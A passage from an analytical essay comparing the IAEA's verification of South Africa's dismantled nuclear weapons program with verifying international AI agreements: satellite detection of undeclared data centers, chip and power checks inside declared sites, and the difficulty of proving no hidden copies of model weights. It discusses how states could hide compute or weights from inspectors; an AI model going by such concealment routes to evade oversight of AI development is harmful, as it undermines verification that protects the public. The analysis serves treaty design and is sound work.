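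The South Africans had already capped the deeper shaft with concrete and photographed the cap. Rodents and birds had left tracks in the concrete while it was wet. Nobody could have broken the cap and poured a new one with the same tracks, so the photograph served the same purpose as the seals the IAEA puts on containers of nuclear material.

### Building 5000

The 1992 team also asked to see Building 5000, in the south-west of Pelindaba. The AEC described it as a "general purpose critical facility" that its reactor group had abandoned in the early 1980s. A critical facility is a laboratory where physicists bring pieces of uranium together until a chain reaction can just sustain itself, which is common work in civilian nuclear research. The building was unoccupied and contained only a little radioactive waste and some old equipment from elsewhere on the site, which fit the AEC's description.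 The team took samples and left.

Experiments in Building 5000 had in fact helped engineers design the bomb. The IAEA's 1993 report lists a critical facility among the AEC's early steps toward a weapon, and Kelley describes the experiments. Around 1979, engineers stacked plates of 80 percent enriched uranium into a rough sphere weighing 35 kg, which contained 28 kg of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity. They surrounded it with steel 10 cm thick to reflect neutrons back into the uranium. The sphere was close enough to the bomb in mass and geometry to test the designers' computer programs. If the programs correctly predicted when the sphere would become critical, the designers could trust the programs' predictions for the bomb.

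The control room was in Building 5200, at a safe distance, but the most dangerous experiment took place in that same building. In 1979 someone laid the two halves of a nuclear device on a table beside a source of neutrons and slowly pushed one into the other with a meter stick. As the halves came together, each neutron from the source set off more fissions. This multiplication, *M*, becomes infinite at the critical point, so 1/*M* falls to zero. The experimenters plotted 1/*M* as the halves moved, then extended the line to zero to find the critical point without reaching it. A block in the gap kept the halves from going too far. The result matched the computer calculations.

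The AEC gave the team an accurate account in 1992 but left out the facility's purpose, which a visit to an empty building could not reveal. The samples could not have revealed it either, because HEU dust would have been consistent with both a research laboratory and a bomb laboratory, and South Africa had already declared HEU at Pelindaba.

### What South Africa did not have to declare

Armscor commissioned the Circle in May 1981. The IAEA and Pabian both put it about 15 km from Pelindaba, while Kelley puts it at 8 km, perhaps measuring in a straight line. It stood in a hollow in the middle of a large, noisy vehicle-testing ground and was supposed to look like a storage depot from above. About 150 people could work there at a time, and most came by bus. A roof over the parking area hid the vehicles, and the staff's request for an outdoor volleyball court was refused. Factories that handle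 explosives usually have earth banks around them, which analysts look for in satellite images. The Circle instead had thick walls, and ceiling panels that would blow out into the attic in an accident.

South Africa had no duty to put the Circle on its list, because the site held no HEU by September 1991. Armscor had also sent the AEC the equipment for melting and casting HEU. The shafts at Vastrap held no nuclear material either.

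Kelley writes that the weapons stayed at the Circle until 1993, intact except for their HEU, in case the government wanted to restart the program. This conflicts with Stumpf's account, in which the dismantling was essentially complete by June 1991. The IAEA says only that the sensitive parts had been destroyed or damaged beyond re-use by 23 March 1993. If Kelley is right, South Africa had both the uranium and the rest of the bombs, a short drive apart, throughout the first round of visits. Even so, the non-nuclear parts would not have belonged in an inventory of nuclear material.

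In fewer cases, inspectors saw or heard of something and did not recognize what it was. These include the ramp at Vastrap, the purpose of Building 5000 and Gouriqua, a site on the south coast. In 1992 the AEC said it had once chosen a site in that area for a research reactor. The team did not visit because nothing had been built there. In 1993 it learned that the planned reactor would have been able to produce plutonium and tritium, which are useful in more advanced weapons. But a visit would have shown only rudimentary groundwork.

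The inspectors never saw the Circle. South Africa had offered to open any location they named, but they could not name a site they did not know about. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country has an undeclared weapons plant, and that visits to known sites would miss it 95 percent of the time. If the visits find nothing, the chance falls only to about 19 percent.

### The visits of 1993

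After the disclosure, South African officials listed the places connected with the program, and the team added others. Groups of about twelve people visited in April, June and August 1993. Kelley stresses that these visits were voluntary. The first team had visited only two of the twelve places in the table, Pelindaba and Vastrap.

| Place | Part in the weapons program |
|---|---|
| Pelindaba | Early research, the first device and all the HEU |
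| The Circle | Manufacture of the later devices and storage of all six |
| Advena, near the Circle | Laboratories for more advanced weapons, barely finished when the program ended |
| Somchem, near Cape Town | First experiments with the gun mechanism |
| Vastrap | Two test shafts |
| Potchefstroom | Explosives tests at a small bunker on military land |
| Witbank | Temporary storage of the first device in an abandoned coal mine |
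| Roedtan | Vault in an ammunition depot, built to store devices |
| Kentron Central, near Pretoria | Recruitment and purchasing |
| Gouriqua | Site of the planned reactor |
| Naschem | None declared, but it had equipment for studying explosions |
| Alkantpan | None found, but it had hosted tests of uranium ammunition |

The site visits benefited from having someone who knew what bomb parts look like. In Advena's measuring laboratory, an inspector found polished steel blocks on a shelf, made to the exact dimensions of the bombs' uranium pieces. Technicians had used the blocks to calibrate the machine that checked those pieces. The manager said that the blocks had been there when he arrived and that he did not know what they were for. Most safeguards inspectors would probably have overlooked them. Kelley was the only IAEA employee with clearance to examine weapon designs, and the 1992 report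 mentions no weapons experts.

At Somchem, an ammunition plant, inspectors learned that staff had been experimenting with depleted uranium in armor-piercing weapons. According to Kelley, the AEC had cast and machined the metal without safeguards and without telling higher authorities. The officials from Armscor and the Department of Foreign Affairs who were escorting the team had not known about it and were greatly embarrassed. Depleted uranium still counts as nuclear material, so the IAEA had to follow up. The investigation led to the Alkantpan firing range, where the team found some perforated armor plates but no link to nuclear weapons.

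### Matching parts to logbooks

The 1993 team had to verify the destruction of six weapons that no outsider had seen. Officials had destroyed most of the design documents, but Armscor had kept the "build-history" logbook for each completed weapon and for the experimental devices. Kelley says the records showed when and where each part was made, and that many parts had been approved despite missing a specification. These small failures make the records more believable, since a forger would have had little reason to invent so many.

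For the deliverable weapons, there were also brief handwritten lists of the components that workers had taken apart. The team checked these lists against the logbooks, and both against the identification numbers on the surviving parts. The IAEA reported that the numbers agreed. Some parts were easy to find. Kelley recalls that pieces of the heavy tungsten–copper shell that surrounds a bomb's core were on pallets in Advena's main warehouse, next to the cleaning supplies.

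The comparison could give evidence of another weapon only if inspectors found a part whose number appeared in no logbook. A logbook entry for a part that nobody could produce proved nothing, because South Africa said it had destroyed many of the parts. For the first device and the experimental ones, nobody had kept a list of what was dismantled. The comparison would also have missed an extra weapon if its parts and logbook were both hidden. The uranium accounts were a better check for such a weapon, because it would have needed about 55 kg of HEU.

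### What counted as "rendered useless"

South Africa could always drill new shafts in the desert, so it agreed with the IAEA that the existing ones would count as "rendered useless" once reopening them was harder or more expensive than building new ones.

The team used a similar standard for weapon parts. It considered a part destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if nobody could recognize its function, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building it again. Some of the South Africans' work fell short. They had cut up the gun barrels, for example, but Kelley thought the pieces could still have served as models. The team recommended completely destroying anything that could reveal the design of the core, and Kelley says the destruction took a few more years.

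The standard removes the head start that old equipment would give a new program, but it does not establish how long a new program would take. Workers built the deeper shaft at Vastrap between October 1975 and November 1976. At that pace, a government that had filled in its shafts could build another in a little over a year. It could have produced bombs even faster, since Armscor completed four between June 1988 and March 1989, although Armscor had first spent most of the decade fixing a safety defect.

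### Machine tools and centrifuges

The Circle's machine tools were too useful to scrap. A lathe that has shaped HEU can make ordinary metal parts once it is clean, and the IAEA accepted that workers would decontaminate the machines and put them to commercial use. Much of the equipment went to other arms factories. The IAEA monitored certain machine tools and presses until 2004, when a special mission returned to the main sites, inspected the equipment again and interviewed staff. The mission saw no nuclear activity at the places that had once been able to support the program, and the special monitoring ended.

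Not all civilian use of the program's equipment was harmless. The Circle's hot press, built from a gun barrel, had made the tungsten–copper pieces for the bombs. After the program ended, an ammunition factory used it to make electrodes for high-voltage switches. Kelley writes that inspectors later discovered the press had also made magnets of the kind used in gas centrifuges. In 1993 Advena was advertising such magnets in a sales brochure. Kelley thinks the magnets were probably for South Africa's own centrifuge program, and that the work may later have helped the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied centrifuge technology to Libya and other countries.

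In 1992 the IAEA team toured the centrifuge laboratories at Pelindaba, where it saw rotors, test stands and a hall intended for 48 machines. The IAEA's report that year mentions carbon-fiber rotors and records the AEC's statement that it had abandoned the work in 1991. Kelley complains that the IAEA ignored South Africa's centrifuges and did not give them even a footnote in its summary, which is true of the 1993 report but not of the 1992 one.

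At Somchem in 1993, the South Africans kept the inspectors occupied with a publicity film, which included a long section on winding fiber into tubes for missile bodies. The same technique can make centrifuge rotors. The inspectors asked to see the winding shop, but the South Africans refused, saying that centrifuges were outside the scope of the visit. Kelley learned years later that Somchem had made the carbon-fiber tubes for the centrifuge program. The IAEA had seen rotors at one site and was asking about the factory at another, but it never connected the two in its published reports.

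The refusal also qualifies the IAEA's statement that South Africa had arranged access to all the facilities the team asked to visit. The statement is accurate if Somchem counts as a single facility, since the team entered the site. Kelley's account of the refusal is the only one, and it can no longer be checked against the daily records of the visits because the IAEA lost or shredded them.

### A trace of HEU at Potchefstroom

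Kelley writes that environmental sampling "played almost no role" in South Africa, although in Iraq dust from surfaces at Tarmiya exposed a false cover story. Sampling works best when a state denies having had nuclear material in a place, and South Africa had already admitted to producing HEU. The IAEA's 1992 report says that the team took samples at Vastrap and Pelindaba but gives no laboratory results.

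The exception was the firing site near Potchefstroom. Kelley says it was one of the few unknown facilities that inspectors discovered in 1993. Armscor's engineers had built a bunker there in 1985 to study implosion weapons. In their most ambitious test, in 1990, they surrounded an aluminum ball with explosives and set them off at six points. They hoped to find six even dents in the ball, which would show that the detonators had fired together. The explosion started a brush fire that drove everyone away, including visiting VIPs, and the engineers never found the ball.

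The inspectors collected a metal fragment from the site. They did not sample the soil, because natural uranium in the ground makes soil samples hard to interpret. The laboratory found a trace of HEU on the fragment, though nobody had declared any at the site.

The inspectors questioned the South Africans without revealing that the laboratory had found a slight trace of HEU. They learned that workers at the Circle had machined the metal parts for the test on the same lathes they used for HEU. Kelley considered the matter resolved, though he can only hope that the questions were not leading. The trace could instead have come from an implosion experiment using HEU, which would have meant a more advanced program than South Africa had admitted. Contamination from the lathes better explains such a small amount, and the IAEA's audit had found that all the HEU supplied to Armscor had been returned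 to the AEC.

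## Finding undeclared data centers

From above, the Circle could be mistaken for a storage depot. A large data center is harder to disguise, because it uses as much electricity as a town and turns nearly all of it into heat, which outdoor machinery usually has to remove. Inspectors could therefore search for undeclared data centers. Their chance of finding one depends mainly on how much power it uses.

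### What shows on the outside

Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of a data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organization finds and measures data centers, describes rectangular units with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. Some sites have cooling towers, which release heat to the air through fans several meters across. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building and look like cooling units without fans. A large data center also needs a substation, which in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. In China the substation is often inside a separate building, so an analyst trained on American sites could overlook it.

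A factory or warehouse may have one of these features, but the combination is unusual. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a huge building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. Its guidance applies to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and to images with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel or finer. Counting the small fans on a chiller requires about 30 centimeters per pixel.

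Such images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, one set covering a country the size of Spain would cost about $7.5 million. A government could easily afford that, but someone would still have to work out which buildings to investigate further.

Signs of construction narrow the search. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are taken frequently and show cleared land and new roofs, though they are too coarse to show cooling fans. Epoch AI's researchers once knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large cleared area, then recognized the buildings on it because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

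Thermal images can show whether a building is in use. SatVu, which sells such images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they can reveal, days or weeks before the owner's announcement, that a new center has started running. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared especially promising for finding concealed centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest a more specific sign: the temperature may stay in a narrow range all day because the chips run constantly. But they doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from other data centers, and expect some trouble telling either from other industrial buildings. Heat is probably better evidence that a known data center is running than that an unknown building is a data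 center.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike most offices and shops, a data center draws nearly the same power at 3 a.m. as at noon, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues propose estimating a site's computing power from its energy use, but they expect this to reveal only large violations. Inspectors would also have to get the records from an electricity company in the country they are checking.

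Building permits are more informative where they exist. Diesel generators pollute, so an American developer normally needs an air-quality permit that gives their number and capacity. The application may also include blueprints and the owner's name. This works well for commercial projects, but a government hiding a data center would be unlikely to publish these documents.

### Epoch AI's catalogue

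Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a public database that combines all these sources. The researchers usually start with a news report, a company announcement or somebody else's list. Sometimes they get lucky: while looking for one of Meta's sites in a business park, they found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site as well. They then count the cooling units and estimate how much power the computers use:

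IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that goes to the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

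Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, provided the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the team first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Estimating the number of chips is harder. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a building holds, what type they are, or how much power they use. Epoch AI's results answer much of the objection about power. But Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip type from who owns the site and when it opened, and inspectors would not know who owned an undeclared building. The type matters a good deal because, among the largest sites for which Epoch AI gives both figures, a megawatt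 of IT power supports between about 790 and 1,240 H100-equivalents.

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its data center catalogue covered 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, the estimate had risen to 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The catalogue now has 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts.

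Epoch AI's limited coverage, rather than concealment, explains the other 54 percent. Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It began its search in the United States and is still extending it to other countries. It also says that many sites under 100 megawatts are missing and that together they could hold a significant share of computing power.

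The 96 sites also do not show how well Epoch AI could find a secret data center, because their owners did not try to hide them and announced many of them. To measure how well a search finds undeclared centers, someone would have to give analysts only images of a region, without news reports or permits, and see how many of its data centers they found.

### Where the 10-megawatt figure comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 10-megawatt figure comes from Joshua Clymer's program *Data Center Classifier* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the only four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

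Four misses are weak evidence for a boundary at 10 megawatts. The sample contained no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit for this program could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report how many larger centers the sample contained. A program that misses one large center in ten would still have about a 35 percent chance of finding every one in a sample of 10, and about a 4 percent chance in a sample of 30.

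Koopmanschap and Barten also give no rate of false alarms, and a search of a whole country would depend on it. If the country has 100,000 buildings of roughly the right size and the detection program wrongly flags 1 percent of them, inspectors have 1,000 buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on a single analysis. They say it proves that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, and they add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

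They support the figure with a separate argument about cooling:

| Size | Power | Cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of those up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers, including many hospitals and hotels |
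| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Two to six air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 43% have packaged air conditioning |

A center with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, and a cluster of tall cooling towers would look odd beside such a small building. But not every large center has cooling towers. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, one of the world's biggest, uses rows of air-cooled chillers, the equipment that the table assigns to a 1-megawatt site. A 10-megawatt center would need about ten large chillers, which would still stand out beside a small building. Amazon's standard design is harder to spot because it can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

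The conversion from megawatts to chips is also approximate. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. With the 14 percent that Epoch AI adds for other computing equipment, 10 megawatts of IT power supports about 6,900 H100s instead of 10,000. Newer chips do more with the same power. At Abilene's ratio, 10 megawatts supports about 12,400 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts at that site in the third quarter of 2028, or about 22,900 for every 10 megawatts. Satellite images show cooling equipment, so the detection limit is an amount of heat, and the computing power a site can have while staying below that limit keeps growing as chips become more efficient.

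All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment lowers the odds of finding a data center of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

### Which limits a search could support

Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on what the agreement prohibits. Only four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit on training. For each of those limits, the table lists the estimated number of H100s a violator would need to reach it in 90 days, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server's power.

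| Training limit | H100s needed | Power | Chance of finding the site from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 320 | 0.3 MW | Poor |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (one proposal) | 3,200 | 3 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (two proposals) | 320,000 | 320 MW | Good |

A violator who could wait a year would need about a quarter as many chips, but breaking the highest limit would still take a site of about 80 megawatts. At the other extreme, the draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limit for declarations at 16 H100s, which fit in two servers that no satellite will find.

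### Why the search fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of chips under inspection, bringing every new chip under inspection, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each task, they look for the cluster size below which the available methods stop working. They conclude that as clusters get smaller, the methods for finding hidden chips fail first.

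To prevent misuse, inspectors would keep every known chip in a monitored building and could cut the power as a last resort. A lower limit would mean more buildings and higher costs, but each chip would be no harder to watch. So few factories make chips that authorities could track every new chip, or halt production if tracking failed. As dangerous models came to need less advanced chips, a secret chip factory might become feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers inspectors would have to look for by then.

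Smaller hidden data centers are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings of that size to check. The paper cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. In the United States alone, millions of ordinary businesses draw about as much power as the smallest of these data centers. Smaller sites also have fewer employees and leave fewer documents.

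The paper's argument about the search is convincing, but it partly assumes its favorable conclusions about the other two tasks. It assumes that governments carry out the controls successfully and leaves open how the United States and China would check that the other had done so. A country that secretly let new chips out of its own factories would defeat the controls without building anything very small.

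If the controls on new chips work, inspectors need to search for undeclared data centers mainly when a state joins, but this holds only while the size limit for declaring a cluster stays the same. If an agreement first exempted clusters below 10,000 chips and later lowered the limit to 1,000, inspectors would have to search again for sites that nobody had been required to declare. Hidden chips would also become more useful as training methods improved.

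### Why RAND and Oxford are more confident

Baker and colleagues, the RAND team, think that states could eventually become confident that no large data center is hidden. That confidence would come mainly from checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, and from whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They list satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. They concede that chips sold before these checks began, which an initial AI declaration has to cover, would be "a challenge".

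They also aim to find larger data centers. Their threshold is at least thousands of chips, and they suggest it could be as high as hundreds of thousands. They would raise it as the frontier advances, because they doubt that any agreement can keep a particular capability out of reach forever. Koopmanschap and Barten consider an agreement that tries to do this, so its threshold has to fall every year. Violators would soon be too small to spot from above, whereas a rising threshold would make them easier to spot.

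Unlike RAND, Harack and colleagues at Oxford expect training to spread across many small data centers. They are mostly optimistic about a different problem, proving what known chips are computing. For that they propose special equipment inside data centers and a neutral center where both sides can run tests on secret data. If small sites matter as much as they assume, the satellites they count on will do little to deter incomplete declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the existing literature, including the RAND and Oxford reports, does not assess where enforcement stops working as the necessary computing power shrinks.

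The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing power is detectable because large-scale AI development needs so much equipment, which makes it easier to monitor than data or algorithms. It is easier to monitor than they are, but that doesn't mean it is easy to monitor, since data and algorithms fit on a disk.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because nobody in it claims that satellites alone could verify a declaration. Satellite searches would be a strong check on compliance with an agreement that restricts only the largest training runs, but if the limit were near 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to get nearly all their evidence from chip records and people.

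### Checks inside a declared center

A state could also keep undeclared chips inside a declared building. Satellite images wouldn't reveal them, so inspectors would have to go in and count. Suppose Morland declares a data center with 8,000 H100s in 1,000 servers, with four servers to a rack. Inspectors should find 250 racks, which they could count in an afternoon. They would also have to check the type of rack, because one of Nvidia's newer racks holds 72 B200 chips. 250 of those racks would contain 18,000 chips, each much faster than an H100.

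Next, inspectors would check serial numbers. A sample drawn from Morland's own list cannot reveal undeclared servers, so they should pick servers at random from the floor and look for their numbers on the list. If one server in ten is undeclared, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one.

The electricity meter offers a check that does not depend on labels. At 10.2 kilowatts each, the 1,000 servers could draw 10.2 megawatts. Adding Epoch AI's 14 percent allowance for other computing equipment brings this to 11.6 megawatts, and multiplying by its usual factor of 1.4 for cooling and other losses gives a peak of 16.3 megawatts for the whole site. Data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so the meter should show an average of 9.8 to 13 megawatts.

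Suppose it shows 15. At normal levels of use, that would mean between 9,200 and 12,300 chips instead of the declared 8,000. But the declared chips could also have used that much by running at 92 percent of capacity, perhaps during a long training run. Inspectors would ask for the job logs before accusing anyone.

A normal reading would not rule out undeclared chips. If the real average were 60 percent, the site could hold almost 2,700 undeclared H100s and still use no more than 13 megawatts. A monthly electricity bill can therefore reveal that a center is twice its declared size, but not that it is a fifth larger than declared.

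Inspectors could remove the uncertainty about cooling by metering the computers' own power supply. They could then ask the operator to switch off every declared server for an hour. If the supply still carried 1 megawatt more than the network and storage equipment needed, the equivalent of nearly 700 H100s would be running in the building. Owners would dislike the interruption, and the test would miss any chip that was not running at the time. Baker and colleagues instead propose permanent sensors, one per chip or, if the parties accept larger errors, one per rack. Inspectors would compare the readings with the work the owner says the chips did.

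Rack counts and serial numbers cover only the rooms that inspectors enter, and the team at Vastrap was in the right building but didn't learn what was under the floor. The RAND paper suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a facility against its design, including visits during construction, to confirm that it has no hidden rooms. Most data centers in an initial declaration would already be built, so inspectors would have to measure the rooms and compare the total with the building's outside dimensions.

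## Weapon designs and model weights: why absence of copies is hard to prove

Inspectors in South Africa could weigh uranium and compare the result with fifteen years of plant logbooks, but they had no such test for the weapon designs. Anyone with a photocopier could have duplicated a drawing without leaving a mark on the original.

### The weapons program's papers

The dismantling procedures de Klerk approved in July 1990 called for destroying the design information, but officials did not destroy most of the classified documents until 17 to 23 March 1993, the week before his disclosure. Inspectors first entered the weapons buildings on 25 March, so they never saw those documents.

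The surviving papers included the logbook for each bomb, handwritten lists of dismantled parts, and some drawings and photographs. In the PNNL conversations, Perricos recalls spending about four days in a vault cross-checking these papers. He could not read Afrikaans, the language of the records, so he brought a Norwegian colleague who could follow the text after spending years at Mol, in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

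According to the IAEA's 1993 report, the team then recommended that South Africa keep these papers for three months, in case anyone had further questions, and then destroy them too. Perricos says the inspectors loaded the records onto large trucks, drove them into the desert and burned them. He remembers these as all the records of the program, which must be an exaggeration if officials had already destroyed most of them in March.

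Perricos wanted the papers burned because a state that kept them would be "ready to do it all over again". But he admitted, "You can't guarantee there are no records." The South Africans told him that, for their own security, they had never allowed copies. That is plausible for a secret weapons program, but he had no way to check it.

The program also had software, which is even easier to copy than paper. The AEC had written computer programs to simulate the bomb, and the IAEA's report does not mention what became of them. South Africa said it had made its computerized test equipment useless by destroying the software that ran it. The IAEA reported this as a statement by the authorities, and it is hard to see how an inspector could have confirmed that no one had kept a copy.

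A hidden set of drawings would have been much less dangerous than hidden HEU. Kelley calls the South African weapons extremely elementary. Anyone who followed the drawings would still have needed about 55 kg of HEU for each bomb. Accounting for the uranium therefore limited the harm an undetected copy could do.

### Preventing spread and preserving proof

The first of Kelley's six lessons for future disarmament is not to destroy evidence before someone has analyzed it thoroughly. South Africa had dismantled its weapons before the inspectors arrived, so they had to rely on circumstantial evidence. In Iraq, inspectors blew up a building and later asked the Iraqis what it had been for.

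Perricos and Kelley are both right, because a logbook that shows how many bombs a country built also helps someone build another. Keeping the archive for three months was a compromise that gave the 1993 team time to pursue the questions it could think of, but not ones that came up later. For example, Kelley and Stumpf disagree about how much of the weapons was still intact between 1991 and 1993, and the dismantling lists might have settled the question.

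The IAEA's own files did not survive intact either. Perricos gave his notes to Blix, who had an assistant lock them in a safe. They passed from one Director General to the next, and Perricos does not know what happened to them. Kelley writes that the IAEA restricted its inspection reports and photographs to a few people in Vienna and kept no set elsewhere. It lost the day-to-day files in the late 1990s, and some of them turned up in 2008 and were shredded. Neither man says whether Perricos's notes were among them. If the notes still exist, the IAEA, which had South Africa's records burned, still has a partial copy of what was in them.

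The IAEA took a different approach in Libya, where inspectors found drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon after the country gave up its nuclear program in 2003. According to Kelley, they had come from Pakistan. The Director General first wanted them destroyed on the spot, but then realized they were important legal evidence. He agreed to hand them to a nuclear-weapon state because everyone involved thought the IAEA's security was too weak to protect them. Kelley says it is impossible to know whether these were the only copies. Since the drawings came from abroad, the supplier may well have kept a set.

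### How large a model is and how fast it copies

The size of a weights file is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification from the research organization FAR.AI, puts the weights of the most powerful models at several terabytes.

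The table gives the time to copy such a file over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, a common speed inside data centers. It also gives the number of H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, needed to hold the file.

| Parameters | Bytes each | File size | Time to copy | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 1 | 0.2 TB | 4 seconds | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 20 seconds | 13 |
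| 1 trillion | 2 | 2 TB | 40 seconds | 25 |
| 3 trillion | 2 | 6 TB | 2 minutes | 75 |

Copying to a cheap drive takes longer, perhaps an hour and a half for a terabyte, but the drive fits in a pocket.

An undeclared ingot from the Y Plant would have left gaps in the uranium and electricity records. Copying a model uses a negligible amount of electricity and leaves the original file unchanged. If a developer declares three copies and has four, the three declared files will pass every measurement. No input is missing, so inspectors cannot draw up a balance.

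### Private, stolen and published models

Arvenia, the invented country with one ambitious AI company, declared an unpublished model with three known copies. While only the company has the weights, inspectors can monitor the routes by which they could leave. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it promising to keep weights inside a data center with strong security and monitor the building closely. If inspectors limited the site's outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, sending out a terabyte would take about eleven and a half days, even using the whole connection, which gives someone a chance to notice. Inspectors would also have to search people for drives. None of this helps with copies made before the inspectors arrived, which are the ones an initial AI declaration has to cover.

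If a foreign intelligence service has already stolen the weights, Arvenia's declaration is honest but undercounts the copies. The company may never find out, because it still has its own files. Arvenia could also give the model to an ally and, if anyone found out, call it a theft. Inspectors could look for a large transfer in the company's network logs, but the company keeps those logs and might have deleted or edited them. The state that received the model ought to declare it, but it may not have joined the agreement.

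Once a developer has published weights openly, no state can recall them. Thousands of people may have downloaded the file within a day, many of them in countries outside the agreement, and deleting the original page does not remove their copies. A declaration can record which model was published and when, but governments can then restrict only what people do with it, mainly by controlling the chips needed to run it or train it further. The United Nations similarly contrasts data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share, with chips, which governments can physically restrict.

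### Fingerprints of declared models

Inspectors can identify a declared model by its hash, a short string calculated from the whole file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the weights, so a developer can share the hash without revealing the model.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests requiring developers to lodge hashes of every saved version of a model, and of its intermediate training data, with at least one independent body. If an inspector later asks for one of those versions, the developer must produce a file with the matching hash. This would partly resolve the conflict over South Africa's papers, because the outside body would hold proof of what existed without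 holding the secret. However, somebody would still have to keep the secret itself, because the hash is only useful if there is a file to check against it.

Hashes can also show that a model in use is the one that evaluators tested. Some AI chips can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The chip hashes the code and weights loaded there and signs the result with a secret key, so an outsider can compare the hashes from the test and from later use. The AViD account states that current methods can feasibly prove which version of a model is running and that such proof is commercially useful. It adds that Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

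The protected area is only as trustworthy as the company that designed the chip and manages its keys. It offers limited protection against physical attacks on the chip, and current versions are usually impractical for the largest models. They may be good enough for a company and its auditor, but two rival governments would need stronger assurance.

Hashes are a poor way to search for hidden copies. Suppose inspectors scan a disk for the hash of a known model. Changing one parameter out of a trillion changes the hash, so the scan would miss the altered copy even though it behaves the same. Storing the weights at one byte each instead of two also changes the hash. A scan would find only copies that nobody had bothered to alter, and only on disks the inspectors already had.

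Watermarks can survive more changes. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training, lists several methods that plant a signal in the training data or procedure, which someone can later detect by querying the model. A developer could use such a signal to recognize its stolen model if the thief offered it to the public, but not if the thief kept it for private use, because outsiders couldn't query it.

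### Matching training runs to chip-hours

A state with a hidden model must have either copied it or trained it. Training a large model takes a lot of computation, so inspectors can estimate whether the state's known chips had time to train any undeclared models. Researchers call this compute accounting. It resembles the calculation of how much HEU the Y Plant could have made.

Arvenia's commercial data center has 3,000 H100s, which provide about 26.3 million chip-hours a year. Suppose the operator's ledger accounts for 92 percent of them as declared training runs, customers' jobs and repairs. That leaves about 2.1 million chip-hours. With 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, they amount to

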